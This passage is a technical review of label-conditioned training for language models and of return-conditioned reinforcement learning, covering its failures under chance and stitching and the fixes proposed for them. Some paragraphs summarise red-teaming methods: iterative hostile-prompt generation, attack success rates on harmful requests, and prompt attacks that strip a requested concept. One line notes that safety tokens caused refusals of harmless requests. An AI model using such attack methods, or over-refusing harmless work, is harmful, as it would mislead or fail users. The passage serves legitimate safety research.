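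The common summary that the labels don't reduce capability is fair for general language but not for code. Korbak and colleagues found that conditionally trained models did slightly better than the ordinary one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Of the methods that used feedback, conditional training also came closest to ordinary pretraining on a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each. On HumanEval, a test of writing working Python programs, every method that used feedback did worse than ordinary pretraining, except that filtering caught up when the model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training was not the best of these methods on HumanEval. Its text was also somewhat less varied than the ordinary model's.

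### Adding the labels late

Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and correct its behaviour afterwards. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and switched to labelled text for the remainder. On personal information, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the model with labels only in the second half and 0.0023 for the model with labels only in the last tenth. There was also a clear gap in toxicity.

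This result is weaker evidence for starting early than it looks. A model that gets labels from the start also gets more labelled text in total, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of early feedback from the effect of more feedback. Starting late was also a disadvantage because adding two unfamiliar tokens to a trained model made it worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. Even so, the last tenth of training is large compared with the finetuning budgets common at the time, which were often below 2%.

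Models trained with labels from the start also resisted hostile prompts better. Korbak and colleagues had the language model InstructGPT write prompts meant to draw out bad text. In each round, they showed it four prompts from a growing pool, favouring those that had worked best so far, and asked for twenty more. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary one on toxicity and personal information. The model with labels throughout took ten rounds to score as badly on personal information as a model with late labels did after one. The scores kept getting worse from round to round, though, with no sign of levelling off. A "good" token in front of a hostile prompt makes bad text less likely, but a persistent attacker can still find prompts that produce it.

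### Why keep text that nobody wants repeated

With unlimited data and a perfect learner, deleting bad text and labelling it would give the same result. A model trained on filtered text learns the distribution of good text, while a model trained on labelled text learns the distributions of both good and bad text and generates good text when conditioned on the "good" label. The same reasoning explains why filtered imitation tied with the Decision Transformer on robot tasks. Any advantage of labels must come from limited data or from situations the filtered data leave out.

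In the simpler case, where data is limited, filtering discards text that is still useful for training. A model can learn grammar, vocabulary and facts from a rude sentence, and a badly formatted program may still run. If the same network trains on good and bad examples, it can use what it learns from the bad ones when it produces good ones. Filtering prevents this, and the remaining documents have to be repeated to fill the same training budget. The capability losses from filtering in Korbak and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation.

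Users will still write the kinds of text that filtering removes from the training data. A model trained only on polite text has no examples of how a reasonable person responds to abuse or to a dangerous request. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues against simple filtering for this reason, because it can leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured the share of harmful requests that a model of 1.7 billion parameters fulfilled after safety training and then harmless finetuning on mathematics. This attack success rate was 38.8% when the model was pretrained on ordinary web text, and rose to 43.8% when it was pretrained on only the safest text.

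The evidence is mixed, since filtering was one of the two most robust methods in the hostile-prompt tests of Korbak and colleagues, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can continue an offensive passage inoffensively by drawing on the polite text it was trained on, whereas it must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and it can learn little about such requests from clean data. Filtering may well be good enough when the aim is only to avoid a style of writing.

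### Codes, stars and correctness labels

Control tokens are older than the Decision Transformer. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model of 1.63 billion parameters with a control code in front of every text. The codes came from structure the texts already had, such as the website a text was taken from, so no one had to score the texts. The model learns $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of text $x$ given code $c$, instead of $p(x)$.

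CTRL has around 50 control codes, and one of them, Reviews, takes a rating. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used a high rating to get positive text from CTRL and a low one to get negative text. Reviewers were rating the product, so a high rating produces praise, which may be badly written. A control token conditions the text on whatever its label measured in the training data, which may not be what the label's name suggests.

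GitHub stars have a similar problem, because they measure the popularity of a whole project, and a popular project can contain poor files. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a family of code models, put a label for the repository's star count in front of each file's code with a probability of 20%, so the model also learned to work without one. It sorted the counts into five groups, from 0 to more than 1,000, to keep the model from overfitting to exact numbers.

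#### Correctness labels in AlphaCode

A test of whether a program works is much closer to a return. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) trained a model on solutions to programming contest problems, each tagged as correct or incorrect, and then used the "correct" tag when generating new ones. AlphaCode combined this conditioning with search by generating many programs per problem, discarding those that failed the example tests, and submitting at most ten.

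The published table shows the effect of this step by adding AlphaCode's improvements one at a time to a model with one billion parameters.

| Programs drawn per problem | Problems solved before the correctness step | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

With a thousand sampled programs, the step raised the share of solved problems by more than half. With a million, the difference was 0.8 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. This is roughly what one would expect if the tag makes correct programs more common among the samples. A large enough search finds a correct program anyway if the model can produce one, so the tag mostly reduces the number of samples needed. The step also trained the model to predict whether a solution is correct, and the table doesn't show how much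 of the gain came from that task rather than the tag.

The search accounted for most of the performance in either case. The tests discarded more than 99% of the programs. Increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million after the correctness step more than doubled the share of problems solved.

#### PaLM 2, Quark and SteerLM

Google's PaLM 2, a large general-purpose model from 2023, used control tokens that mark the toxicity of text. Korbak and colleagues mention it as follow-up work that got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. Tagging only a fraction avoids scoring the entire corpus, which can be expensive.

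Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2022, brings back the loop of upside-down reinforcement learning. The current model writes a batch of texts, a scoring program ranks them, and the algorithm divides the ranking into equal groups called quantiles. The model then trains on the texts with their quantile's reward token in front, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. To generate new texts, the algorithm prompts the model with the top quantile's token. The score needed to reach the top quantile rises as the model improves, whereas a fixed "good" label keeps the same standard.

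SteerLM, from 2023, replaces the single score with several. A separate model rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and the language model learns to produce a response from a prompt plus a list of ratings. A user can then ask for a very helpful response with no humour. The user chooses the balance between attributes when using the model, instead of the developer fixing it in training.

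Both systems use supervised training to pursue the goals of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two approaches may be more similar than they appear. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

These designs keep different amounts of information about the score. Two tokens keep one bit, while five groups or a set of quantiles keep somewhat more. The forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* presents software that keeps the whole number and converts it into an input vector with a learned linear function, as the Decision Transformer does. The post suggests that this could make training more efficient, but reports no experiment. However, each exact value has fewer examples, which is why StarCoder used groups.

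### Tagged pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Maini and colleagues used a token to steer generation away from harmful text rather than to request good text. They inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful training passages and never in safe ones. During generation, the program keeps several partial answers and extends each with possible next tokens. It discards the half of these candidates after which the warning token is most probable, then keeps the remaining ones with the highest overall probability under the model.

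This is a search that uses the model's own label prediction as the score. It uses the knowledge in the label more directly than a "good" prefix does, but it requires extra computation at every token.

The tags were only one part of a larger programme. The attack success rate was 38.8% with ordinary web text. It fell to 33.6% when Maini and colleagues mixed safe text with harmful passages that a language model had rewritten to explain the risks. Invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request lowered it to 25.1%, and articles with moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The full method, with the tags, lowered it to about 8%, so the tags account for roughly 12 points of the 30-point drop.

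Maini and colleagues also report that tags added only in finetuning left the rate at about 30%, almost four times as high, which they take as proof that labels belong in pretraining. The comparison does not show how much the timing of the tags contributed, because the model with late tags had ordinary pretraining and so also lacked the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons. Those alone had brought the rate down to 20%.

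#### Labels that raise capability

Most of the work so far used labels to suppress a fault. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used them to improve a model's mathematics and coding. They had an existing 30-billion-parameter language model grade each document on its writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, then put the overall grade at the start of the document as one of five labels from "low" to "high".

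A model with 7.5 billion parameters was trained from scratch with labels on only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data. It averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained the ordinary way. Its score was higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (53.9 compared with 42.2), but lower on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (56.1 compared with 58.1). The ordinary model had the same choice of prefixes in testing, so the gain does not come merely from a helpful word in the prompt.

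In experiments that continued the training of an existing model, the model trained with quality labels performed about as well without a label as one trained the ordinary way, and improved only when prompted with a high-quality label. This supports the role of conditioning. It also matches the theory, because a model that reproduces all its data when given no label should be about as good as that data.

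Labels had mixed effects on models that had already trained on trillions of tokens. One model, trained on 18 trillion tokens, scored 92.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Further training on a specialised mathematics dataset lowered its score to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them. On code, the labelled version scored about ten points higher than the unlabelled one on HumanEval but almost five points lower on MBPP, another programming test. In finetuning on curated conversations and solutions, labels raised average scores by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, probably because such data contain few weak examples for the labels to distinguish.

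Cui and colleagues estimate that training with quality labels can reach the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for grading. Part of the benefit may come from the grader's knowledge, since the grader is a larger and more capable model, and its labels give the smaller model information about which documents are good.

#### A separate channel for the request

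A control token in the prompt competes with all the text that follows it. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the labels their own input. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has one network that reads labels and another that writes text. The writing network can use the labels at every step, but the text can't change how the model represents them. The labels are 844 features of meaning rather than "good" and "bad". Another language model's internal activity determined which labels each stretch of text received. A user can ask for each feature to be present or absent.

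Castillo and colleagues tested the design by asking for a concept in the response, then letting an attacker add text to the prompt to remove that concept from the response. One attack used a language model to propose and refine the added text. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score, while two comparable models that received the request as part of the prompt kept 26% and 19%. When they finetuned another model, Pythia, to follow a SteerLM-style list of features, it kept 73%.

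These competing models differ from Mancelle-3B in data, training and design. A better-controlled experiment compared models of about 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. Under the various attacks on the prompt, the version with the separate channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the best competing model scored at most 0.83. However, an attacker who can write directly into the network's internal values removes most of this protection.

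The channel also has drawbacks. Mancelle-3B did slightly worse than the comparable Pythia model on most benchmarks, scoring 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the training data nearly ten times, which they did partly to reduce the amount of text they had to label. Labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining.

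*MOSAIC* (2026) leaves an existing pretrained model unchanged and learns fewer than ten control tokens for each category of safety rule. Each category's rules apply only when its tokens are in the input. The paper lists interference between rules, the number of possible combinations, and refusals of harmless requests as difficulties. Learning the tokens takes much less work than labelling a corpus, but they can only steer the model towards behaviour that pretraining has already made possible.

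### Asking for quality in plain language

Most users have no access to control tokens and write something like "The following answer was written by an expert" instead. A model without quality labels can still respond to this, because it has to work out from the context what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo and colleagues express this with a hidden source type, here called $k$, such as an encyclopedia or a discussion forum:

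$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) \;=\; \sum_{k} P(k \mid \text{text})\; P(\text{next token} \mid k, \text{text}).$$

Here "text" means everything written so far. The model in effect makes one prediction for each source type and averages them, giving more weight to the types that fit the text better. An expert prompt changes those weights. With a reliable control token, the user supplies the source type $k$ directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

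How far the prompt shifts the model's guess depends on who uses such phrases in the training data. Suppose experts wrote 10% of the documents on some medical topic and stated their expertise in 2% of those. If non-experts make the same claim in 1% of theirs, perhaps to advertise a product, the phrase raises the probability of an expert source from 10% to only 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.009) = 18%. The user's own writing is also evidence, so if the question after the phrase reads like a careless forum post, the model may shift its guess back towards forum answers.

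Cui and colleagues took a model trained on unlabelled documents and gave it short written critiques that describe high-quality work in the relevant subject. It averaged 49.6 over the eight benchmarks, compared with 46.8 when the available prefixes were the five quality labels or nothing. MATH rose from 39.6 to 48.7 and HumanEval from 37.2 to 46.0, while MBPP fell from 52.5 to 49.8 and two other scores did not change. They then trained a model with such critiques in front of its mathematics and code documents, and it averaged 55.7. A plain-language request to an unlabelled model therefore produced about a third of the improvement that the same kind of request produced after training with real labels.

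Besides a claim of expertise, these critiques include a description of a good document in the subject, so some of the gain may come from specifying the kind of text wanted, such as a worked solution. The phrase "written by an expert" alone gives less information and may not help as much.

Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, so a request for expert quality can work as an instruction as well as a clue about the source. Castillo and colleagues found that plain instructions could steer well-trained chat models about as strongly as Mancelle-3B's separate channel, as long as nobody interfered. When they trained the Pythia model on conversations that followed such instructions, it responded even more strongly than Mancelle-3B and kept 85% of its concept score under the attack that had left the ordinary chat models with 26% and 19%. Their tests covered topics and styles rather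 than quality, but the result agrees with Cui and colleagues' finding that a plain-language request has much more effect when the training data contain examples of that request being met.

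## When conditioning on high return picks the wrong action, even with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a perfect learner, a return-conditioned policy takes each action exactly as often as the behaviour policy took it in episodes that reached the target. The policy can still choose the wrong action, because some of those episodes may have reached the target by luck, and because the best behaviour may be spread over several episodes, none of which contains all of it.

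The problem of luck mostly doesn't show up in standard benchmarks. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the D4RL robot tasks and the Atari games are deterministic or close to it, so the same action in the same state almost always has the same result. When someone drives a car or holds a conversation, the same action can have different results.

### What the guarantee requires

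Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $f(s)$ be the target return in state $s$, and let $J(\pi_f)$ be the average return of the policy that follows these targets. Their Theorem 1 says that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

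where $s_1$ is the starting state. The theorem has three assumptions.

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy reaches exactly the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
- **Near-determinism.** Every action in every state has one normal reward and one normal next state, and the environment departs from them with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state can still be random.
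- **Consistency.** The target falls by the reward received at each step, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The Decision Transformer's subtraction rule ensures this.

The proof compares the real environment with one where every action has its normal outcome. In the second environment, a sequence of actions either reaches the target or doesn't, and conditioning gives no probability to sequences that don't. Chance in the real environment adds two errors. The chosen actions may earn something other than their normal return, which adds at most $\varepsilon H^2$ to the error. The policy may also choose a sequence that reached the target in the data only by accident, which adds at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha + 1)H^2$.

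The $1/\alpha$ comes from dividing by $P(g \mid s)$ in Bayes' rule. If 2% of the episodes in a one-step task reach the target and 1% of actions have an abnormal outcome, abnormal outcomes could account for half of the successes. The share they can account for grows as the target becomes rarer.

In a ten-step task with 5% return coverage, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% limits the shortfall to 2.2 points out of a possible 10. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the bound is 22 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10. In a deterministic environment the bound is zero, so the policy earns exactly the return the user asks for. It is optimal if the user asks for the best achievable return and the data contain that return. Q-learning doesn't need a target return, and with unlimited data that cover the relevant states and actions, it finds the best policy even in random environments.

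The theorem measures how far the average return is from the target, and a bad decision is not always the cause of that gap. If the only available action gives 1 point one time in ten and 0 otherwise, a user who asks for 1 point gets 0.1 on average.

### Luck in the training data

A second action turns this shortfall into a mistake. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, here with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, action 1 always pays 0.9. Action 2 pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy took each action half the time. If the user asks for a return of 1, the reweighting formula gives

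$$P(\text{action 1} \mid g = 1) \;=\; 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.5 \times 0.1} \;=\; 0.$$

The policy therefore always picks action 2 and earns 0.1 on average, when it could have earned 0.9. Every recorded return of 1 came from action 2, and the nine failures for each success don't affect the policy's choice because they ended with a different return.

Action 2 is the right choice for someone who has no use for a return below 1, because action 1 never gives that much. Most users want a high average return, though, and for them asking for 1 was a mistake. They should have asked for 0.9, which only action 1 ever gives. To do so, they would have to know that 0.9 is the best achievable average, and estimating that number is a large part of what return conditioning was supposed to avoid.

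Knowing the best average isn't always enough either. In the gambling environment of Paster and colleagues, the data contain three actions in equal shares. One always pays 1, which is the best possible average. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. When the user asks for 1, the matching episodes include all the safe choices and half of these gambles. The policy gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

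$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The evidence against the gamble is in the episodes that lost, and conditioning on a return of 1 removes them.

### A case that no target can repair

In a third example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, action 1 pays 1 nine times in ten and action 2 pays 1 one time in ten. Both pay nothing otherwise. The behaviour policy usually made the wrong choice and took action 1 only 10% of the time. The successes in the data then come equally from both actions:

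$$0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09.$$

A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. This is much better than the behaviour policy's 0.18, but well below the 0.9 available from action 1. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for it leads to action 2 about 99% of the time. The earlier defence doesn't work here, because action 1 is also the better choice for someone who cares only about getting exactly 1.

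In a deterministic version of this one-step task, each action would either always reach the target or never reach it, so conditioning would eliminate the bad action however often the behaviour policy had taken it. With chance involved, success is only nine times as likely after the good action as after the bad one. The behaviour policy takes the bad action nine times as often, so conditioning on success makes the two actions equally likely.

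### Chance in the upside-down loop

Collecting new data and conditioning again solves the problem as long as every round uses the same command. If the agent took each action half the time, conditioning on success again would raise the odds in favour of action 1 to nine to one, and another round would raise them to 81 to one. But upside-down reinforcement learning trains one network on many commands, which interfere with each other.

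Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) rewrote the loop as a formula in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. The new policy for a command is the average of the old policies for all commands, reweighted by each action's chance of success. The averaging therefore dilutes what the agent had learned about one command with its behaviour under the others.

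The counterexample has two actions and a single step. The agent is told to end in either room 0 or room 1, each equally often. Each action leads to its matching room 60% of the time and to the other room 40% of the time. The best policy takes the action that matches the requested room and succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose the agent starts with this best policy. Its data contain both actions equally often, and among the episodes that ended in room 0, 60% used the right action and 40% used the wrong one. Supervised training copies these proportions, so the new policy picks the right action only 60% of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, barely better than the 50% for random choice. Further rounds and more data don't change this rate. The method diverges in the sense that it moves away from the optimum even when it starts there.

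The analysis simplifies the practical algorithm. It omits the preference for the best past episodes that Srivastava and colleagues built into their version, and it treats commands as states to reach within a given number of steps. A target return can be expressed this way if the state records the reward so far. Schmidhuber had reserved this version of the loop for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in others, but later implementations also ran it in random environments.

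Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it often worked anyway. They prove that the loop comes close to optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. After any fixed number of rounds, adding a tiny amount of noise to a deterministic environment does only a little harm. They prove the same for infinitely many rounds under extra conditions, including that the deterministic environment has a single optimal policy. They don't need these conditions if each new policy sometimes chooses actions uniformly at random, a variant that closely resembles the Online Decision Transformer.

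In environments that are already random, this stability can disappear. In one example, the success rate jumps when the transition probabilities change by an arbitrarily small amount. The results apply to finite environments with exact probabilities, so they don't include the errors a neural network would add. The results give some reassurance about simulated robots with slight noise, but little about tasks in which chance plays a large part.

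### Percentile cuts and noisy ratings

Asking for a top percentile instead of an exact return doesn't remove the preference for luck. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, found the same effect in an older search method. The cross-entropy method draws candidate solutions from a distribution, keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores, fits the distribution to those and repeats. When the scores are noisy, this procedure optimises a quantile of the score instead of its average. (The 95% quantile, for instance, is the score that 95% of outcomes do not exceed.)

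In the example where action 1 always returns 0.9, the 95% quantile is 0.9 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. A method that optimises this quantile prefers action 2, even though action 2's average return is only 0.1. Conditioning once on the top 5% of episodes also picks action 2, because all of those episodes are lucky outcomes of that action. Conditioning on the top 55% works better in this example, because it includes every episode that returned 0.9 or more. Ten elevenths of those episodes used action 1, so the resulting policy has an average return of about 0.83.

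The exponential tilt has a similar bias if it acts on the returns of single episodes. At $\beta = 1$, it gives action 2 a probability of 32%. At $\beta = 50$, that probability reaches 94%, because the small difference between returns of 0.9 and 1 outweighs how often action 2 returns 0. A stronger preference for high returns can therefore lower the policy's average return.

Goschin and colleagues also propose Proportional CE, a variant that optimises the average, and report that it can improve solutions in noisy test environments. Reward-weighted regression avoids the bias too, because an action's total weight is its frequency multiplied by its average return. In the same example, one round of this method gives action 1 a probability of 90%.

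The quantile result matters for text whenever an answer's rating depends on who rates it. Suppose half of a model's answers are plain explanations, which every rater scores 7 out of 10. The other half are jokes, which one rater in five scores 10 and the rest score 4, for an average of 5.2. With one rating per answer, the top 10% consists entirely of jokes. A model trained with a "top 10%" label would learn to tell jokes when given that label, although most raters prefer the explanations.

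Averaging more ratings per answer reduces the problem, because the average estimates the expected score, while a single rating can be high by luck. With five raters, a joke averages more than 7 only if at least three of them like it, which happens about 6% of the time. Jokes then make up about 29% of the top tenth, and with twenty raters they almost disappear from it.

The classifier labels of Korbak and colleagues don't have this problem, because a fixed program always gives the same text the same score. The program can still make consistent errors, which averaging can't remove. Luck does affect scores that depend on something outside the text, such as how a user replies or how popular a software project becomes.

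### Joining parts of different episodes

Conditioning can also fail without any randomness. "Stitching" means combining the good part of one recorded episode with the good part of another. Dynamic programming does this naturally, but return conditioning in general can't, because it attaches a label to a whole episode.

Suppose half of the delivery runs from a depot go to a yard, and the other half go through a junction to a dead end. All of these runs earn a return of 0. Other runs start at a warehouse, pass through the same junction and continue to the customer for a return of 1. The best route from the depot is through the junction to the customer. The data contain both parts of this route, but no single run includes both. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the same example without the delivery story.

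If a user at the depot asks for a return of 1, the conditional probability is undefined, because no run from the depot earned anything. If the user asks for 0, the robot goes to the junction half the time. It has received no reward, so its target there is still 0, and it turns into the dead end, as all earlier runs from there with a return of 0 did. The user could raise the target to 1 at the junction, but the robot would still reach the junction only half the time. A Decision Transformer fails even with the raised target, because its input includes the start at the depot, and no recorded run from the depot continued to the customer.

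Q-learning learns from each step separately. It learns from the warehouse runs that the junction is worth 1, then uses that value to evaluate the step from the depot to the junction, so it doesn't need a complete example of the best route.

Neural networks sometimes generalise beyond such tables, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested two of them in a simulated maze. When most runs from the start led towards the useful junction, a small return-conditioned network without history did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the Decision Transformer failed. After they added runs that led from the start in another direction, the small network failed too. It had apparently been following the usual behaviour until it reached a state from which runs in the data reached the goal, which works only if that behaviour leads to such a state.

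Data that contain every action in every state don't solve the problem either. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state, with no earlier history, fails in some deterministic environment with such data, where its return is at least half a point below the best possible. The proof uses two environments with different rewards that produce the same training examples of state, return-to-go and action. The environments can't be distinguished from these examples, so any method trained on them must do badly in at least one. A second theorem extends the result to Decision Transformers with any length of history, assuming that they respond to unfamiliar inputs with a mixture of the behaviour in the data.

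Q-learning can learn to stitch, but with a neural network it needs a network that can represent every intermediate value estimate as well as the final one. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of environments in which a two-layer value network has to grow in proportion to the number of states, while a return-conditioned policy of fixed size is enough if the data contain expert episodes.

### Taking luck out of the condition

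One way to remove the effect of luck is to condition on expected return instead of the return an episode happened to get. In the gambling environment, every episode with the bad gamble would get the label −2.5, including those that won. Conditioning on a return of 1 would then select only the safe action, however often the behaviour policy gambled, because the label no longer depends on chance.

ESPER, Paster and colleagues' method, computes such labels with a neural network that sorts episodes into clusters. The training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict what the environment will do next. A cluster of all gambles helps to predict the action without revealing the outcome, which a cluster of only winning gambles would reveal. ESPER then labels each episode with the average return of its cluster and trains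 an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these labels.

This follows from a theorem in the same paper. With unlimited data, a conditioned policy can reliably produce a requested outcome if and only if knowing the outcome doesn't help predict the next state once the past states and actions are known. Every outcome meets this condition in a deterministic environment, but the return usually violates it in a random one.

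The paper reports each method's best performance on three random tasks, averaged over three runs and scaled so that 1 is the best possible average.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues designed these benchmarks to expose the problem, so the results show that ESPER works where luck matters, but not how often luck matters in practice. ESPER adds a clustering stage with two competing objectives whose weights need tuning. It also brings back some value estimation, because it has to predict the average return of each kind of behaviour. But it learns this directly from recorded returns, rather than building estimates on other estimates as Q-learning does.

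*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) identifies two gaps in ESPER. ESPER removes the effect of chance in the next state but not in the reward. It also still conditions on a single number, so if two quite different ways of acting have the same average return, the policy blends them.

Their own method conditions on a learned description $z$ of the future. Training requires that $z$ contain no information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the history and the current action already provide. In terms of mutual information, which is zero when one quantity says nothing about another,

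$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0.$$

The description can therefore record what the agent will do but not whether it will be lucky. To choose actions, the program samples many descriptions, predicts the average return for each with a value network, and runs the policy with the one that has the highest prediction. Yang and colleagues proved that the prediction equals the true average return if the two constraints hold exactly and the networks make no errors.

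Yang and colleagues tested their method on the example that no target return can fix, using 1,000 recorded choices. Return conditioning and imitation of only the successful choices both picked the two actions equally often, as the formula predicts. Their method came close to the best possible average return at every noise level they tried. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. With nearly expert data, their method and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation, but their method still learned a reasonable policy.

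Dichotomy of Control relies more on value estimation than ESPER, because it uses a value network to choose which behaviour to request. It also brings back search, though over descriptions of behaviour rather than single actions. It doesn't provide stitching, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Supplying the missing episodes

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, address stitching by changing the return labels. They first train CQL, the conservative form of Q-learning, to estimate the value $\hat V(s)$ of each state. Then they go backwards through each recorded episode and compute new returns-to-go:

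$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\ \hat V(s_t)\big).$$

In the delivery example, CQL would ideally assign the junction a value of 1. The first step of a recorded run from the depot to the junction and into the dead end would then have a label of 0 + max(0, 1) = 1. From this label, the Decision Transformer learns to go from the depot to the junction when conditioned on a return of 1. CQL is designed to underestimate values rather than overestimate them, so the formula should replace a label only when the recorded behaviour was worse than what was possible.

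Yamagata and colleagues tested this on mazes designed to require stitching, where the agent gets a reward only at the goal and an expert scores 100. For the last column, they discounted later rewards in the new labels as CQL does, which made the two quantities in the formula comparable.

| Maze | Decision Transformer | CQL | Relabelled returns | Relabelled, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
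| U-shaped | 31.0 | 94.7 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 41.8 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 2.3 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The results in the last column look as good as CQL's overall, but the largest maze needed a different discount factor. Yamagata and colleagues also chose their settings with access to the environment, which a true offline learner doesn't have.

The method also inherits errors from Q-learning. On the medium-replay data for the Walker robot, with all reward moved to the last step, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and relabelling lowered the Decision Transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6. A much stronger conservative penalty raised it only to 46.9. On the other datasets with delayed rewards, CQL scored far below the Decision Transformer, but relabelling usually did much less damage than that gap would suggest, because the formula uses an estimate only when it is higher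 than the recorded return.

Relabelling requires a complete run of Q-learning, so it reintroduces value estimation during training, though the trained policy picks actions without it. Relabelling also doesn't correct for luck, because the formula keeps the larger of two numbers and a lucky return therefore keeps its high label. In the example with payments of 0.9 and 1, the labels would not change, and a request for 1 would still lead to action 2.

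Zhou and colleagues use a learned simulator instead of value estimates. Their method, MBRCSL, learns to predict the next state and reward from the data, and separately learns to imitate the behaviour policy. It then runs the imitated policy in the simulator. The simulated robot may follow a run from the depot as far as the junction, then continue like one from the warehouse. The method keeps simulated episodes whose predicted return is higher than any in the data, and trains a return-conditioned policy on them.

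They tested this in a maze where half of the recorded episodes reached the goal by a detour and the other half covered only the first part of the direct route. MBRCSL averaged a return of 91.5, higher than the best recorded return of 71.8, while the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and CQL averaged 34.8. In three simulated tasks where a robot arm had to combine two separately recorded skills, MBRCSL succeeded in 48% to 68% of attempts, CQL succeeded in 11% to 34%, and the Decision Transformer never succeeded.

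MBRCSL moves the search into data preparation, where it generates many simulated episodes, scores them and keeps the best. It can therefore select episodes that score well only because the simulator is wrong. In a random environment, it would also select the luckiest episodes, which would make the problem of luck worse. Zhou and colleagues list such environments as an open problem.

### Conditioning on advantage and selecting with a critic

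Advantage conditioning, which labels an action by how its expected return compares with the state's average, can address both luck and stitching. When the behaviour policy takes both actions equally often and their average returns are 0.9 and 0.1, the state is worth 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage takes only action 1. It also takes only the good action in the case that no target return could fix, where the state is worth 0.18 and the advantages are +0.72 for the rare good action and −0.08 for the common bad one.

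RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues used to train Physical Intelligence's robots, uses this kind of label. Its value network learns from recorded returns, like ESPER's return predictor. RECAP estimates an action's advantage by adding the rewards over a stretch of following steps to the predicted value of the state at the end of that stretch, then subtracting the predicted value of the state at the beginning.

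How well this handles luck and stitching depends on the length of the stretch. Suppose the delivery data contain equal numbers of runs from the depot and the warehouse through the junction. Half of the runs through the junction then reach the customer, so the junction's value is 0.5. If the stretch is one step long, going from the depot to the junction has an estimated advantage of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and turning towards the customer at the junction has an estimated advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A policy conditioned on positive advantage can then follow the whole best route, as long as it ignores where the run started. If the stretch covers the whole episode, the step from the depot has an advantage of 0 because its recorded return is 0, and the policy can no longer stitch the routes together. Any luck within the stretch also stays in the estimate.

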